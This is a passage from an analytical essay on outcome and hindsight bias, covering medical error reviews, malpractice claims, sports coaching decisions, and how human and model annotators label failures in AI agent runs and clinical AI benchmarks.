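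Compared with the Dutch supervisors, these doctors changed their reasons more than their recommendations. A study that recorded only the treatment plan would have found no effect. But focus groups are better for describing a change than for measuring it. There was no comparison group that kept talking without hearing the outcome, and people in any long discussion may notice passages they skipped at first. Participants could also have picked up ideas from one another.

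### From the writer to the reader

None of these studies shows whether a biased critique influences its readers. The closest evidence comes from *I knew it all along* (Von der Beck, 2018), in which 176 people wrote a Wikipedia-style article about an invented Spanish dam, using the same eleven short news items. Some also learned that the dam had collapsed. Three raters, who did not know which writers had learned this, judged how strongly each article suggested that a disaster was likely, inevitable and foreseeable. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.49 for writers who knew of the collapse and 1.92 for the others (d ≈ 0.75).

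The writers were told to follow Wikipedia's rules, which require a neutral tone and verifiable facts, but this did not prevent the difference. Writing together had no effect on it. Some articles may have mentioned the collapse and given the raters a clue about what the writer knew. However, articles also suggested disaster more strongly when their writers thought the collapse more likely or more inevitable, as one would expect if the writers' own bias had carried over into the text.

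The Wikipedia article on the Fukushima nuclear plant shows how a text can become biased without containing anything false. Von der Beck compared the version from just before the 2011 disaster with the one from eight weeks later, which an earlier study had found highly suggestive of an accident. The later version was biased mainly because it added facts that people had known before the disaster but had not put in the article, such as the risks of that type of reactor. This is another case of selective noticing, by many writers over several weeks.

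In an online experiment run years after the disaster with 446 people from six countries, those who read the later version rated the accident as 1.21 points more likely on an 11-point scale than those who read the earlier one. They also thought it more foreseeable, but not more inevitable. The later version may have taught some readers real facts about the reactor, in which case part of the shift was justified. But readers can't tell from the article alone how many equally true but reassuring facts the writers left out.

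## Reviews of real cases, where mostly bad outcomes are examined

Outcome bias would make reviewers criticise care more often when the patient did badly. They probably do, but this is weak evidence of bias, because bad care also causes bad outcomes. At the imaginary hospital described earlier, a perfect reviewer who never looked at outcomes would still criticise 25% of the decisions that ended in harm and only 8% of the others. To detect bias in real reviews, a researcher has to know how good the care was, and usually finds out by asking another reviewer, who reads the same file and so also knows the outcome.

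### How cases reach a reviewer

A 48-year-old woman came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. The physician considered a blocked bowel, discussed it with her, and suggested trying a constipation medicine first to spare her a CT scan. The medicine didn't work, and the next day a scan showed a blockage that needed surgery. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) describes how a panel of experts debated whether this was an error. Most thought it was an error if her symptoms had made a blockage likely on the first day, but waiting could have been good practice if a blockage had seemed very unlikely. If the medicine had worked, most people would have approved of the decision, and probably nobody would have reviewed it.

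Reviewing mostly bad outcomes distorts the record even when every reviewer is unbiased. If the imaginary hospital reviews only the decisions that ended in harm, it will find 30 of its 100 careless decisions and miss the other 70, which were just as careless but ended well. Hiding the outcomes from the reviewers wouldn't help, because they never see those 70 files. Still, a hospital with little time for reviews has good reason to start with the cases that ended in harm, since it will find more of its careless decisions that way.

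The trouble starts when someone draws general lessons from the selected files. Suppose that in 40% of the reviewed failures the doctor had skipped a scan. Skipping the scan looks dangerous, but doctors may have skipped it just as often when patients did well. Becker's Hospital Review's *The prevalence of hospital diagnosis errors* describes a large review of 2,428 patients who had died or been moved to intensive care. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 550 of them, or 23%. That is useful for estimating how common errors are among very sick patients, but without patients who recovered it can't show how much more common they are than usual. (Some collections of AI errors contain only failed runs and have the same gap.)

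Reviewing a random sample of cases avoids examining mostly bad outcomes, but it can require reviewing many records. Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) reviewed 30,121 randomly selected hospital records for the Harvard Medical Practice Study, reported in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*.

Malpractice claims are a poor sample of negligent injuries. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, estimated that negligence had injured 27,179 patients in one American state, compared with 3,570 malpractice claims, or 7.6 injuries per claim. Most of the claims they examined did not involve a negligent injury. *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* points out that a negligently injured patient is more than 20 times as likely to sue as other patients. Most claims can still come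 from other patients because negligent injuries are rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 patients suffer one, and 2% of them sue while only 0.1% of the other 99,000 do, there will be 20 claims about negligent injuries and 99 about something else.

### Deaths that reviewers call preventable

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated that medical errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. For such estimates, physicians read the records of patients who died and judge whether better care would have saved them. Hayward and Hofer (2001), in *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors*, examined how much these judgments depend on the reviewer, using 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven hospitals for American veterans.

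The reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable, according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. But in almost every case where one reviewer blamed an error for the death, most of the others disagreed. After adjusting for the variability of the ratings, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of these patients would have lived three months or more in good cognitive health with the best care. *Errors in the report on medical errors* (2001) gives this as roughly one patient per 10,000 admissions.

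Leape, who had worked on the Harvard study, objected strongly. In *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really* (Leape, 2001), he points out that 6% of 111 deaths is seven patients, too few to support a national figure. He also thinks it indefensible to discount an error because the patient was going to die soon anyway. He has a point here on more than ethical grounds, because "preventable" combines a judgment of the care with a prediction about the patient. The same mistake can cause a preventable death in a healthy person and make no difference in a dying one. There can therefore be a good deal of poor care even when few deaths are counted as preventable.

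The disagreement between reviewers is easier to confirm. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, reanalysed the American reviews together with 653 reviews of 191 deaths in England and Wales. They calculated the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between cases. It was 0.23 in the American data and 0.27 in the British. If one review has reliability r, the average of n independent reviews has reliability

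n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.25, it takes 12 reviews of the same death to reach 0.8, a common standard for decisions about individual cases.

Unreliable ratings also exaggerate the number of preventable deaths. Most deaths are not preventable, so many high ratings come from reviewers who happened to be unusually severe. In the American data, the average rating was 12.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. If one reviewer rates a death at 60, the best simple guess at the average reviewer's rating is about 12.4 + 0.22 × (60 − 12.4), or 23, where 0.22 is the reliability on this scale. After a fuller correction, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found that reviewers would on balance judge fewer than 1% of deaths probably or definitely preventable.

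Removing the noise doesn't change the average rating. If the ratings were true probabilities, better care could therefore have prevented about one death in eight in this sample, rather than fewer than 1%, even though hardly any single death passed the 50% mark. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues reject that reading as well. They see no evidence that the ratings do more than rank cases, partly because physicians see more poor care after a bad outcome. They would rather ask reviewers how good the care was.

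Two other large reviews had similar results. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (2015), Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues had experienced doctors review 3,400 deaths in England. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (2017), Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues had four physicians rate each of 480 deaths in Ottawa.

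| Reviews of hospital deaths | Deaths | Rated more likely preventable than not | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayward and Hofer | 111 | 6% of deaths | reliability 0.23 |
| Manaseki-Holland and colleagues, British data | 191 | 9% of reviews | reliability 0.27 |
| Hogan and colleagues | 3,400 | 3.6% of deaths | kappa 0.45 |
| Kobewka and colleagues | 480 | 2.6% of ratings | reliability 0.14 |

(Kobewka and colleagues give 0.68 as the reliability of four reviewers together, but the formula gives 0.39. It gives 0.68 for 13 reviewers, which is how many took part, so the published figure may be a slip.)

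None of these reviews can measure outcome bias, because every patient had died and every reviewer knew it. Kobewka and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that hindsight would make their reviewers more likely to blame a death on a particular error. This would make even their low estimate too high. The reliability figures can't reveal such a bias, since they stay the same if it affects every reviewer equally.

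A reviewer who knows that a patient died may still be too lenient overall, because other pressures can encourage leniency. Leape suspected that Hayward and Hofer's reviewers had heard the figure of 98,000 deaths and wanted to show that medicine was not so bad. In England, the share of deaths judged avoidable fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012–13. Hogan and colleagues include sicker patients, better care and a growing reluctance to criticise colleagues among the possible reasons.

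How closely reviewers read a file also affects what they find. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* describes a hospital committee that reviewed the same records of deceased patients twice. Its verdicts on whether medical care had caused harm were fairly stable, but those on whether the harm was preventable were much less so. It also found more harm the second time. If a death or a lawsuit leads people to read a file more closely, they will probably find more problems, some of which would have turned up in any file read as closely.

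### Malpractice claims

Experts who review a malpractice claim almost always know about the injury. Hugh and Dekker, in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*, trace this knowledge through the Australian claims process, from the claims handlers at the doctor's insurer to the expert witnesses and the judge. More than 90% of claims are settled or dropped, so most outcomes depend on private opinions about whether the case can be defended.

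Expert reviewers often disagree about the same case. Posner, Caplan and Cheney (1996), in *Variation in Expert Opinion in Medical Malpractice Review*, asked pairs of anesthesiologists to assess 103 claims independently. Each pair reviewed the same claim, and they agreed about the care in 62% of claims. The kappa was 0.37, which implies they would have agreed on about 40% by chance.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the agreement doesn't come from knowing the same outcome. Suppose half the injuries are permanent, and reviewers call the care appropriate 60% of the time after a temporary injury and 29% after a permanent one, a shift as large as Caplan and colleagues found in their experiment. If the reviewers otherwise answered at random, kappa would be only about 0.10. The anesthesiologists must also have been responding to something else in the files, presumably the care.

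In an earlier study of claims, pairs of reviewers agreed only slightly when the injury was temporary, and fairly well when it was permanent. Cheney described the study at a meeting reported by Cooper in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*. One suggested reason is that reviewers lean towards "inappropriate" after a permanent injury, so two of them will often agree whatever the care was like. This would raise the percentage of agreement but wouldn't by itself raise kappa. Another possibility is that reviewers more often declined to judge the milder cases. Hugh and Dekker note that in the experiment by Caplan and colleagues, a severe outcome made reviewers harsher and more willing to give a verdict at all.

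Malpractice payments seem to depend more on the patient's injury than on the quality of care. Brennan and colleagues followed 51 malpractice suits for ten years in *Relation between negligent adverse events and the outcomes of medical-malpractice litigation* (1996). Reviewers for the Harvard study had already judged, separately from the courts, whether medical care had injured the patient and whether that care had been negligent.

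| Reviewers' finding | Suits | Decided for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| No injury from medical care | 24 | 10 (42%) |
| Injury without negligence | 13 | 6 (46%) |
| Injury from negligence | 9 | 5 (56%) |

Payment was predicted by the severity of the patient's disability but not by negligence. With only nine negligent cases, though, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The gap between the top and bottom rows is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −24 to 52. The reviewers may also have misjudged some cases, which would make any true link between negligence and payment look weaker.

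Even a firm result would be hard to interpret as evidence of outcome bias. Compensation is supposed to depend on the size of the loss, and a lawyer has more reason to pursue a claim for a lifelong disability than for a bruise. An insurer may also settle a weak claim because losing it would be expensive. Payments would therefore be poor labels for bad care even if no one had misjudged the doctor.

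### Luck in sport

Researchers can get around the link between bad care and bad outcomes by finding cases where only luck separates success from failure. Sport has thousands of such cases, and its records also include the games that went well.

In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015), Lefgren, Platt and Price compared what professional basketball coaches did after very narrow wins and losses. Teams that lose by one point are about as good as teams that win by one, with nearly identical shares of wins in the five games before and after. Yet coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, according to Price's account in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. Across more than 20,000 games, the probability of a change dropped sharply at the line between losing and winning. A coach responding to how well the team had played would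 have no reason to treat that one-point step differently from any other.

The researchers also looked at opponents' free throws, which the coach's team isn't allowed to block. When opponents made 80% of them instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. No team consistently faces poor free-throw shooting, as some would if their coaches told players to foul the worst shooters. Betting markets couldn't predict the luck in opponents' free throws either.

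*Replication* (2023) found the same jump after narrow losses in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, though in some cases it weakened over time. Perhaps coaches or their advisers have learned to discount narrow results.

Gauriot and Page used an even finer margin by studying football (soccer) shots that hit the post or crossbar. They report in The Conversation's *Skill vs luck* that 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away. They matched scoring shots with non-scoring ones taken from within 45 centimetres of the same place, and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance. Journalists nevertheless gave much higher match ratings to the players whose shots went in, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next match. The scorers had not played better after scoring, and there was no reason to expect them to play better next time.

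The playing time is stronger evidence than the match ratings, because a coach choosing the next team is supposed to judge who will play well. A journalist may reasonably think that a rating should include goals, since a goal helps the team however it came about.

*Outcome bias in subjective ratings of performance* (2019) addresses this objection for journalists, using reporters' ratings of 1,157 players in 43 important football matches. Players on teams that won on penalties got higher ratings, even after the researchers excluded everyone who had taken part in the shoot-out. The score was level when the remaining players finished playing, so what other people did afterwards affected their ratings.

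People can also lose their jobs because of bad luck. *Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) measured a football coach's luck by counting injuries to key players on opposing teams, which make the next match easier and which the coach cannot control. Across five seasons in the top five European leagues, clubs were more likely to dismiss coaches who had been unlucky, especially when the team was below its target for the season. Bad luck raised the risk of dismissal more clearly than good luck lowered it. A dismissal is less direct evidence of a mistaken judgment than a rating is, because a board under pressure might know that the coach was unlucky and still want to show supporters that it was acting.

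### From line-ups to critiques

The sports studies address a common complaint about vignettes, that people who read an invented story for a few minutes have no reason to be careful. Coaches watch the whole game, know their players, and lose matches if they choose badly. They also get feedback every week, far more than most physicians or auditors who review other people's decisions. If the outcome still influences coaches, low stakes and limited information can't fully explain the laboratory results.

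Evidence from coaches' line-up changes applies less directly to experts' critiques. A new line-up shows that the coach reacted to the loss, but not which mistakes the coach thought the players had made, or whether those mistakes were real. The psychiatrists and other doctors in the British discussion groups changed their reasons but mostly kept their recommendations, so explanations can change without a matching change in actions. The size of the effect may also differ, because sport has an unusually clear line between winning and losing, while many medical results fall somewhere in between.

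A hospital could run a closer equivalent by comparing reviews of the same slip, such as a wrong dose, in patients who happened to tolerate it and patients who didn't. It would have to choose the slips before anyone knew how the patients had fared, and send the harmless ones for review too.

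## What human and model annotators know when they mark errors by AI systems

Hospitals could review harmless slips along with harmful ones, but datasets of AI errors rarely include mistakes from runs (single attempts at a task) that succeeded. The people who build these datasets usually collect failed runs and ask annotators where the system went wrong, so the annotators know the result before they start reading.

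### Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset that much later work on failure attribution builds on. It contains 184 logs from teams of AI agents, each with its own role, such as browsing the web or reading files. The teams tried to answer practical questions that take several steps of searching and reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the runs that failed. A program assembled the teams for 126 of these runs, which last at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and last up to 130 steps.

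Three experts in AI agents divided the logs among themselves. For each log, the expert named one responsible agent, one step and a reason, and flagged the label if unsure of it. Each expert flagged between 15% and 30% of their labels. The three discussed the flagged labels until they all agreed, and then each checked another's work. The whole process took 84 hours, a little under half an hour per log.

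The written guidelines told the experts to choose one agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. An expert therefore had no way to record that a run failed even though every agent had acted sensibly. The expert's written reason might reveal such a case, but the label looks the same as one for a blatant error.

The experts knew that every run had failed. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they also saw the correct answer, which would have made it easier to spot where a team of agents went wrong. The experts did visit the websites the agents had used to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. This is a sensible check, provided that the websites hadn't changed since the run.

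### How a reasonable step can be a "decisive error"

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ in which agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that step with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, and adjust the later ones so that they are correct too. Call the new run τ′. Then

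Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

If several steps have Δ = 1, the earliest gets the label.

If changing one step would have turned failure into success, that step caused the failure, but it may still have been a good decision. Suppose an agent has to find out when a museum closes and has time to open only one page. The museum's own website is right 90% of the time and a travel blog 60% of the time. The agent opens the museum's website, which is out of date, and gives the wrong answer. The blog had the right closing time, so opening it instead would have led to success, even though the museum's website was the better choice.

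Over 100 such tasks, the museum's website would mislead the agent 10 times. If the two sources err independently, the blog would have been right in 6 of those 10. An annotator who applied the test mechanically would mark the choice of the website as the decisive error in those 6, even though it was the better choice. The dataset would not include the 90 runs in which that choice worked.

Zhang and colleagues' definition should exclude this example, because it applies only to steps that are mistakes. But annotators decide what counts as a mistake, and they do so after learning that the run failed. They are also instructed to name an agent regardless, which removes the requirement that the step be a mistake in the cases where it matters most.

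Taken literally, the definition has another problem. Under it, correcting one step makes every later step correct, so correcting the first mistake, however trivial, always makes the run succeed if it could still have succeeded at that point. A harmless typo at step 2 would be labeled decisive instead of a fatal error at step 8. Under the guidelines, the experts had to identify the agent that made the most serious mistake, so they probably didn't read the definition this way. But a mistake tends to look more serious to a reader who knows what followed.

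The labels can still help a developer find which change would have made a failed run succeed, but they are misleading when someone reads them as grades of the agents' judgment.

### Later datasets and other definitions

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, object that the logs in Who&When show what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. They found that in at least 21% of the 184 cases, a developer could not reliably locate the failure from such a log. The missing inputs, which Baron and Hershey call actor information, are also needed to judge decisions fairly. A reviewer who can't see what an agent knew may guess it from the failure.

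Their own dataset, TraceElephant, includes the inputs and a working copy of each system. It has labels for 220 failed runs, some of them by a single agent that repairs software. Annotators working independently reached a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. They agreed far more than the physicians did when naming cognitive biases. But all the annotators could see how the run had failed, which may have led them to the same step whether or not it was a poor decision.

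In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. Suppose that one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a fact-checking agent lets it pass. TraceElephant blames the checker, because the team could still have recovered until then. Who&When would normally label the agent that invented the fact. Both labels are defensible, but they rest on different definitions of the decisive step.

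Researchers with a working copy of the system can test a suspected step by changing it and running the system again from there. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as decisive if the system succeeds after someone corrects the step and lets the system continue. A re-run is better evidence than an annotator's guess about what would have happened, but agents behave differently from one attempt to the next. If a system would succeed on 40% of fresh attempts, correcting a harmless step would appear to rescue the run 40% of the time. A fair test would compare these re-runs with others in which nobody corrected anything.

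Jin and colleagues labeled their own dataset, ReCast-2K, differently. It contains 1,496 failed runs. Three language models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) each read the whole log of every failed run and named a step. All three agreed on 766 runs, and two of the three agreed on another 346. People reviewed the remaining 384, about a quarter of the total.

Agreement among three models may be weak evidence of a mistake. Jin and colleagues had three other models read the Who&When logs in the same way. These models picked the same step as the human experts in only 22% to 27% of the shorter logs and 3% to 18% of the longer ones. The experts may sometimes have been wrong, but a model and a person who both know that a run failed often blame different steps.

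ReCast-2K also contains 1,044 successful runs. A successful run has no decisive error by definition, so all its steps go into the same category as the non-decisive steps of a failed run. Jin and colleagues point out that steps in this category may still contain errors. Even so, the same careless step can get a different label depending on whether it caused the run to fail.

Other developers avoid the guesswork by planting the errors themselves. Jin and colleagues describe one such dataset, Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failures. Its makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. If the planted errors are real errors, no sound decision is labeled as a mistake. But because the dataset leaves out errors that did no harm, it can't show how often errors are harmless.

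Planted errors also seem easier to find. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step, found 64% of them in the text-only runs of Who&When Pro, compared with 32% and 19% of the labelled steps in the two parts of Who&When. Some of the gap is due to the shorter logs in Who&When Pro, since random guessing also did better there (26%, compared with 16% and 6%).

| Dataset | Labelled failures | Who chose the step | What the label is meant to mark |
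|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | three experts | earliest mistake whose correction would bring success |
| TraceElephant | 220 | experts | earliest point at which failure became inevitable |
| ReCast-2K | 1,496 | three language models, with human review of 384 runs | earliest step whose correction would bring success on a re-run |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | whoever planted the error | planted error that turned success into failure |

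### When knowing the answer helps

If every step of a calculation is valid and the starting facts are true, the answer must be right. A reviewer who knows that the answer is wrong therefore knows that there is a mistake somewhere, and should keep looking until they find it. (A right answer doesn't show that every step was valid, because two errors can cancel out.) In the museum example, an agent can do everything well and still fail, so it isn't reasonable to insist that a failed search must contain a mistake.

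Error labels in mathematics datasets are more reliable because labellers can check each step directly. In ProcessBench, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, experts marked where the error occurred in step-by-step solutions, and a model has to find the earliest wrong step or confirm that the whole solution is correct. Who&When has no option to answer that there was no error. For PRM800K, a large set of human labels on the steps of mathematical solutions, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) deliberately chose many solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer. Labellers who knew this would expect to find an error and might be more suspicious, but their expectation can't change whether a line of algebra follows from the one before.

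To train CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of code, McAleese and colleagues (2024) had people insert bugs into programs and then describe the bugs as if they had found them in a review. These people knew the error itself as well as the result. Their critiques should be accurate about the bugs, but can't show how hard the bugs would have been to notice.

Researchers have used two of the agent datasets to test whether knowing the correct answer helps a language model find errors. Zhang and colleagues ran each of their methods with and without the answer. Accuracy improved in nine of twelve comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in two, although they write that it improved in every case. The largest gain in identifying the step where the error occurred was from 15.3% to 25.5%, for a model reading the shorter logs one step at a time. In TraceElephant, the answer raised the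 average accuracy of each of the five methods, by 1.5 to 6.9 percentage points for identifying the agent responsible and 3.8 to 5.7 for identifying the step.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with human annotators who knew that the run had failed. If the outcome influenced their labels, a model given more information about the outcome may score higher because it makes the same mistake. The improvement suggests that the model is better at finding errors of fact, but doesn't show that it judges decisions more fairly.

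Zhang and colleagues' step-by-step method without the answer comes close to blinding, although they did not design it for that purpose. The model reads the log only up to the current step and judges whether that step contains an error, without being told that the run will fail. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the complete log and is told in its instructions that the solution was wrong.

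| Agreement with the experts, no answer supplied | Step, shorter logs | Step, longer logs | Agent, shorter logs | Agent, longer logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, failure not mentioned | 15.3% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 32.8% |
| All at once, failure known | 13.5% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 53.4% |

The model that didn't know about the failure matched the experts' step slightly more often but was much worse at naming the agent. The comparison can't isolate the effect of knowing that the run failed, because the methods also differ in other ways. A model can lose track of details in a long log, and the step-by-step method stops at the first error it finds.

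### Case files written after the diagnosis

Medical diagnosis is a clearer case of deciding under uncertainty, but it is hard to remove the outcome from a medical file. Developers test diagnostic AI systems on real cases, usually by rewriting hospital discharge summaries. The doctors who wrote those summaries already knew the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) tried to measure how much this matters in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, using 27,489 emergency admissions to an American hospital.

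For 1,053 of these patients, they prepared several versions of each case. One contained only the patient's earlier medical history and what staff had recorded on arrival, such as the main complaint and vital signs. Another was the kind of summary developers use in tests, which a language model had written from the hospital's later notes. A third was the history section of the discharge summary. Four language models read one version at a time and chose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

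| Version of the case | Correct diagnoses, average of four models |
|---|---|
| Information from arrival | 25.4% |
| Test-style summary | 39.7% |
| Discharge history | 45.3% |

Zhu and colleagues set the criteria for success in advance, repeated the comparison on 1,091 other patients, and found gaps of 11 and 18 percentage points. Writing style accounts for little of the difference, since accuracy rose by only 1.5 points when a model rewrote the arrival information as a narrative.

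Deleting the name of the disease is the obvious remedy, and developers already filter for it. Zhu and colleagues deleted diagnostic terms from every version, which lowered all the scores but left the gaps as wide as before. The remaining clues included ordinary descriptions of symptoms, such as "melena", black stool that suggests bleeding in the gut. Someone who knows the diagnosis may include a symptom like this and leave out many others that didn't help explain the illness. The Wikipedia article on Fukushima changed in much the same way after the disaster, when editors added true facts that fit the outcome.

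The gaps are upper limits on the effect of hindsight. A doctor at the bedside would also have asked about symptoms, and the hospital's database contains no notes from that conversation, so some of the extra information was probably available when the patient arrived. The study measured how well models diagnose, not how harshly anyone judges a diagnosis.

For critiques, the study by Zhu and colleagues mainly implies that removing the outcome from a case file may not properly blind a reviewer, because the choice of facts can still suggest it. The researchers had expected a different leak, through the programs that generate results for tests the patient never had. But giving such a program the diagnosis made its laboratory results at most 1.4 percentage points more revealing.

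Seeing the full file can also make the right question seem obvious. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.5 either asked for facts about a patient one at a time or saw the whole case, without the diagnosis, and then picked out the most useful facts. It diagnosed 33.1% of 181 cases correctly after three requests, and 73.5% with three facts chosen after seeing the whole case.

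Some of the model's requests had produced nothing new, but giving it the same number of well-chosen facts still brought its score to 63.0%. In nearly two thirds of the cases, six requests did not turn up the fact it later considered most useful. Ling studied how models select evidence, not how they rate decisions. But a model in this position could easily write "should have asked about the rash" in a critique, even though it would not have asked either.

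### Clinicians rating the decisions of AI systems

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind TraceElephant, comes closer to a review of decisions. It replayed 300 medical cases to seven AI systems, though not every system saw every case. At each point in a case, the system received only the evidence available by then and had to recommend tests, treatment and whether the patient should stay in hospital. Human reviewers rated each decision in a sample of 300 of the 1,289 complete runs for clinical soundness and potential harm.

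The reviewers knew the patient's final diagnosis. They did not see evidence from later in the case, what the real doctors did next, or which AI system they were judging. Three people with clinical backgrounds rated each decision independently, and a senior physician settled the larger disagreements. The recommendations never affected the patient because this was a replay, so the reviewers could not hold a bad result against them. The main risk was hindsight bias from knowing the diagnosis.

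In the cases from one Chinese hospital, an estimated 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one potentially unsafe decision (95% interval 43% to 67%). The figure was 76.2% for cases from an American hospital and 39.6% for a set of teaching cases. Reviewers can therefore find many faults in runs that end well. A dataset that contains only failed runs, such as Who&When, excludes these faults.

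Knowing the diagnosis may have inflated these figures. The most common fault in the Chinese cases was leaving out an urgent action, and an omission stands out more when reviewers know which disease the missing action would have treated. But the diagnosis can also help reviewers notice dangers that the evidence suggested at the time. No group rated the decisions without knowing the diagnosis, so the study can't show which effect was larger.

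A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, rated the decisions in all the runs. It also had access to the diagnosis, but its instructions contained four rules against hindsight, including one against penalising a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supported it. The model still rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the human reviewers' final ratings. The model's and reviewers' ratings agreed poorly on which decisions were potentially unsafe (kappa 0.21).

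This could mean that the model gave the diagnosis too much weight despite the rules. It could also rate decisions harshly in general, since it gave the top rating for soundness to only 6 of 2,735 decisions in the Chinese cases. The human ratings are not a very reliable standard either, because when ten of the reviewers rated the same 50 errors in a pilot study, they barely agreed on which ones could cause significant harm (kappa 0.16).

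Chen and colleagues then tested how a system responds to a critique. They took 150 runs up to the first serious error and let each continue after different kinds of feedback. The reviewers saw the continuations in random order, without knowing which feedback each one followed.

| Feedback after the error | Error resolved at the next decision | New unsafe problem within two decisions |
|---|---|---|
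| "Reconsider", with no reason | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| The problem, the right action and the reason | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Detailed critiques repaired far more errors, but new problems followed them more often. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following a correction after new evidence made it outdated. They had tried to keep hindsight out of the corrections by basing them on the evidence available at the time of the error and checking them against what came later. Hindsight could still enter, because the writer of each correction also received a description of the error from the model judge, which had access to the diagnosis.

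### What happens when a language model knows the outcome

Measuring hindsight bias directly requires a comparison with judgments made without the outcome. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, made this comparison for 90 everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. A model estimated the probability of a consequence under several conditions:

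1. It knew only the situation.
2. It also knew that the consequence had occurred, but had instructions to set this aside and predict from the situation alone.
3. It knew that the consequence had occurred and had to give the same kind of prediction, without the instruction to set it aside.

Every question went to the model in a fresh session, so it had no access to its earlier answers. This is an advantage over experiments with people, who often remember theirs.

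Fischhoff's students still overestimated how likely the reported ending was, even when he told them to ignore it. Jhang tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini at two reasoning settings. When the models were told to ignore the outcome they had been given, their estimates moved slightly away from it in all four setups, as though they were overcorrecting. Jhang had planned to test only for a shift towards the outcome, so the reverse shift was observed but is not a confirmed effect.

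Leaving out the instruction raised the estimates by 3.93 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.85 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher setting. Both figures are below the 5 points that Jhang chose in advance as the smallest effect of interest. They compare the two conditions in which the model knew the outcome, so neither measures how far off the estimates were without the instruction. For example, if a model's estimate was 3 points too low with the instruction, a rise of 3.93 would leave it less than 1 point too high.

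These results depend partly on how the question is asked. When Gemini 3.8 Flash at the higher setting had to give five weighted estimates instead of one, its answers moved about 4.5 points towards the outcome. The situations also come from a public dataset, so the models may have been trained on them. Judging a sentence or two about everyday life is also much easier than reviewing a long log.

Other studies have found signs of hindsight bias in models. Malberg and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and reported evidence of each bias in at least some models. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) had models compare clinical timelines and, according to Jhang, found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when the models were given the outcome. This doesn't necessarily contradict Jhang's own results, because a medical timeline leaves more room for interpretation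 than an everyday situation, and later events can be fair evidence about an ambiguous symptom. Whether a model shows the bias probably depends on the task, and perhaps on whether it is told to ignore the outcome, though withholding the outcome is better protection.

All of these experiments concern probabilities or how evidence is read. A model could estimate a risk correctly and still rate a decision lower because it turned out badly, as people did when they judged gambles on a fair roulette wheel. An annotation usually records a judgment of the decision, so a model that passes Jhang's test could still produce biased labels.

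The simulated survey participants in the bypass experiment approved of the operation about equally whether the patient lived or died. The model behind them may still have had outcome bias, because the stated risk of death was lower in the fatal version. A judge who considered only the odds should have rated the decision higher in that version. Equal ratings could mean that the model ignored both the risk and the outcome, or that the death lowered its rating by about as much as the smaller risk raised it.

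A cleaner test would give a model the same transcript with two different endings and compare its verdicts on the steps before the ending. None of the experiments described here did this. The test would be easy to run, because a model can judge each version in a separate session with no access to the other.

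## How outcome-influenced labels change a reward model

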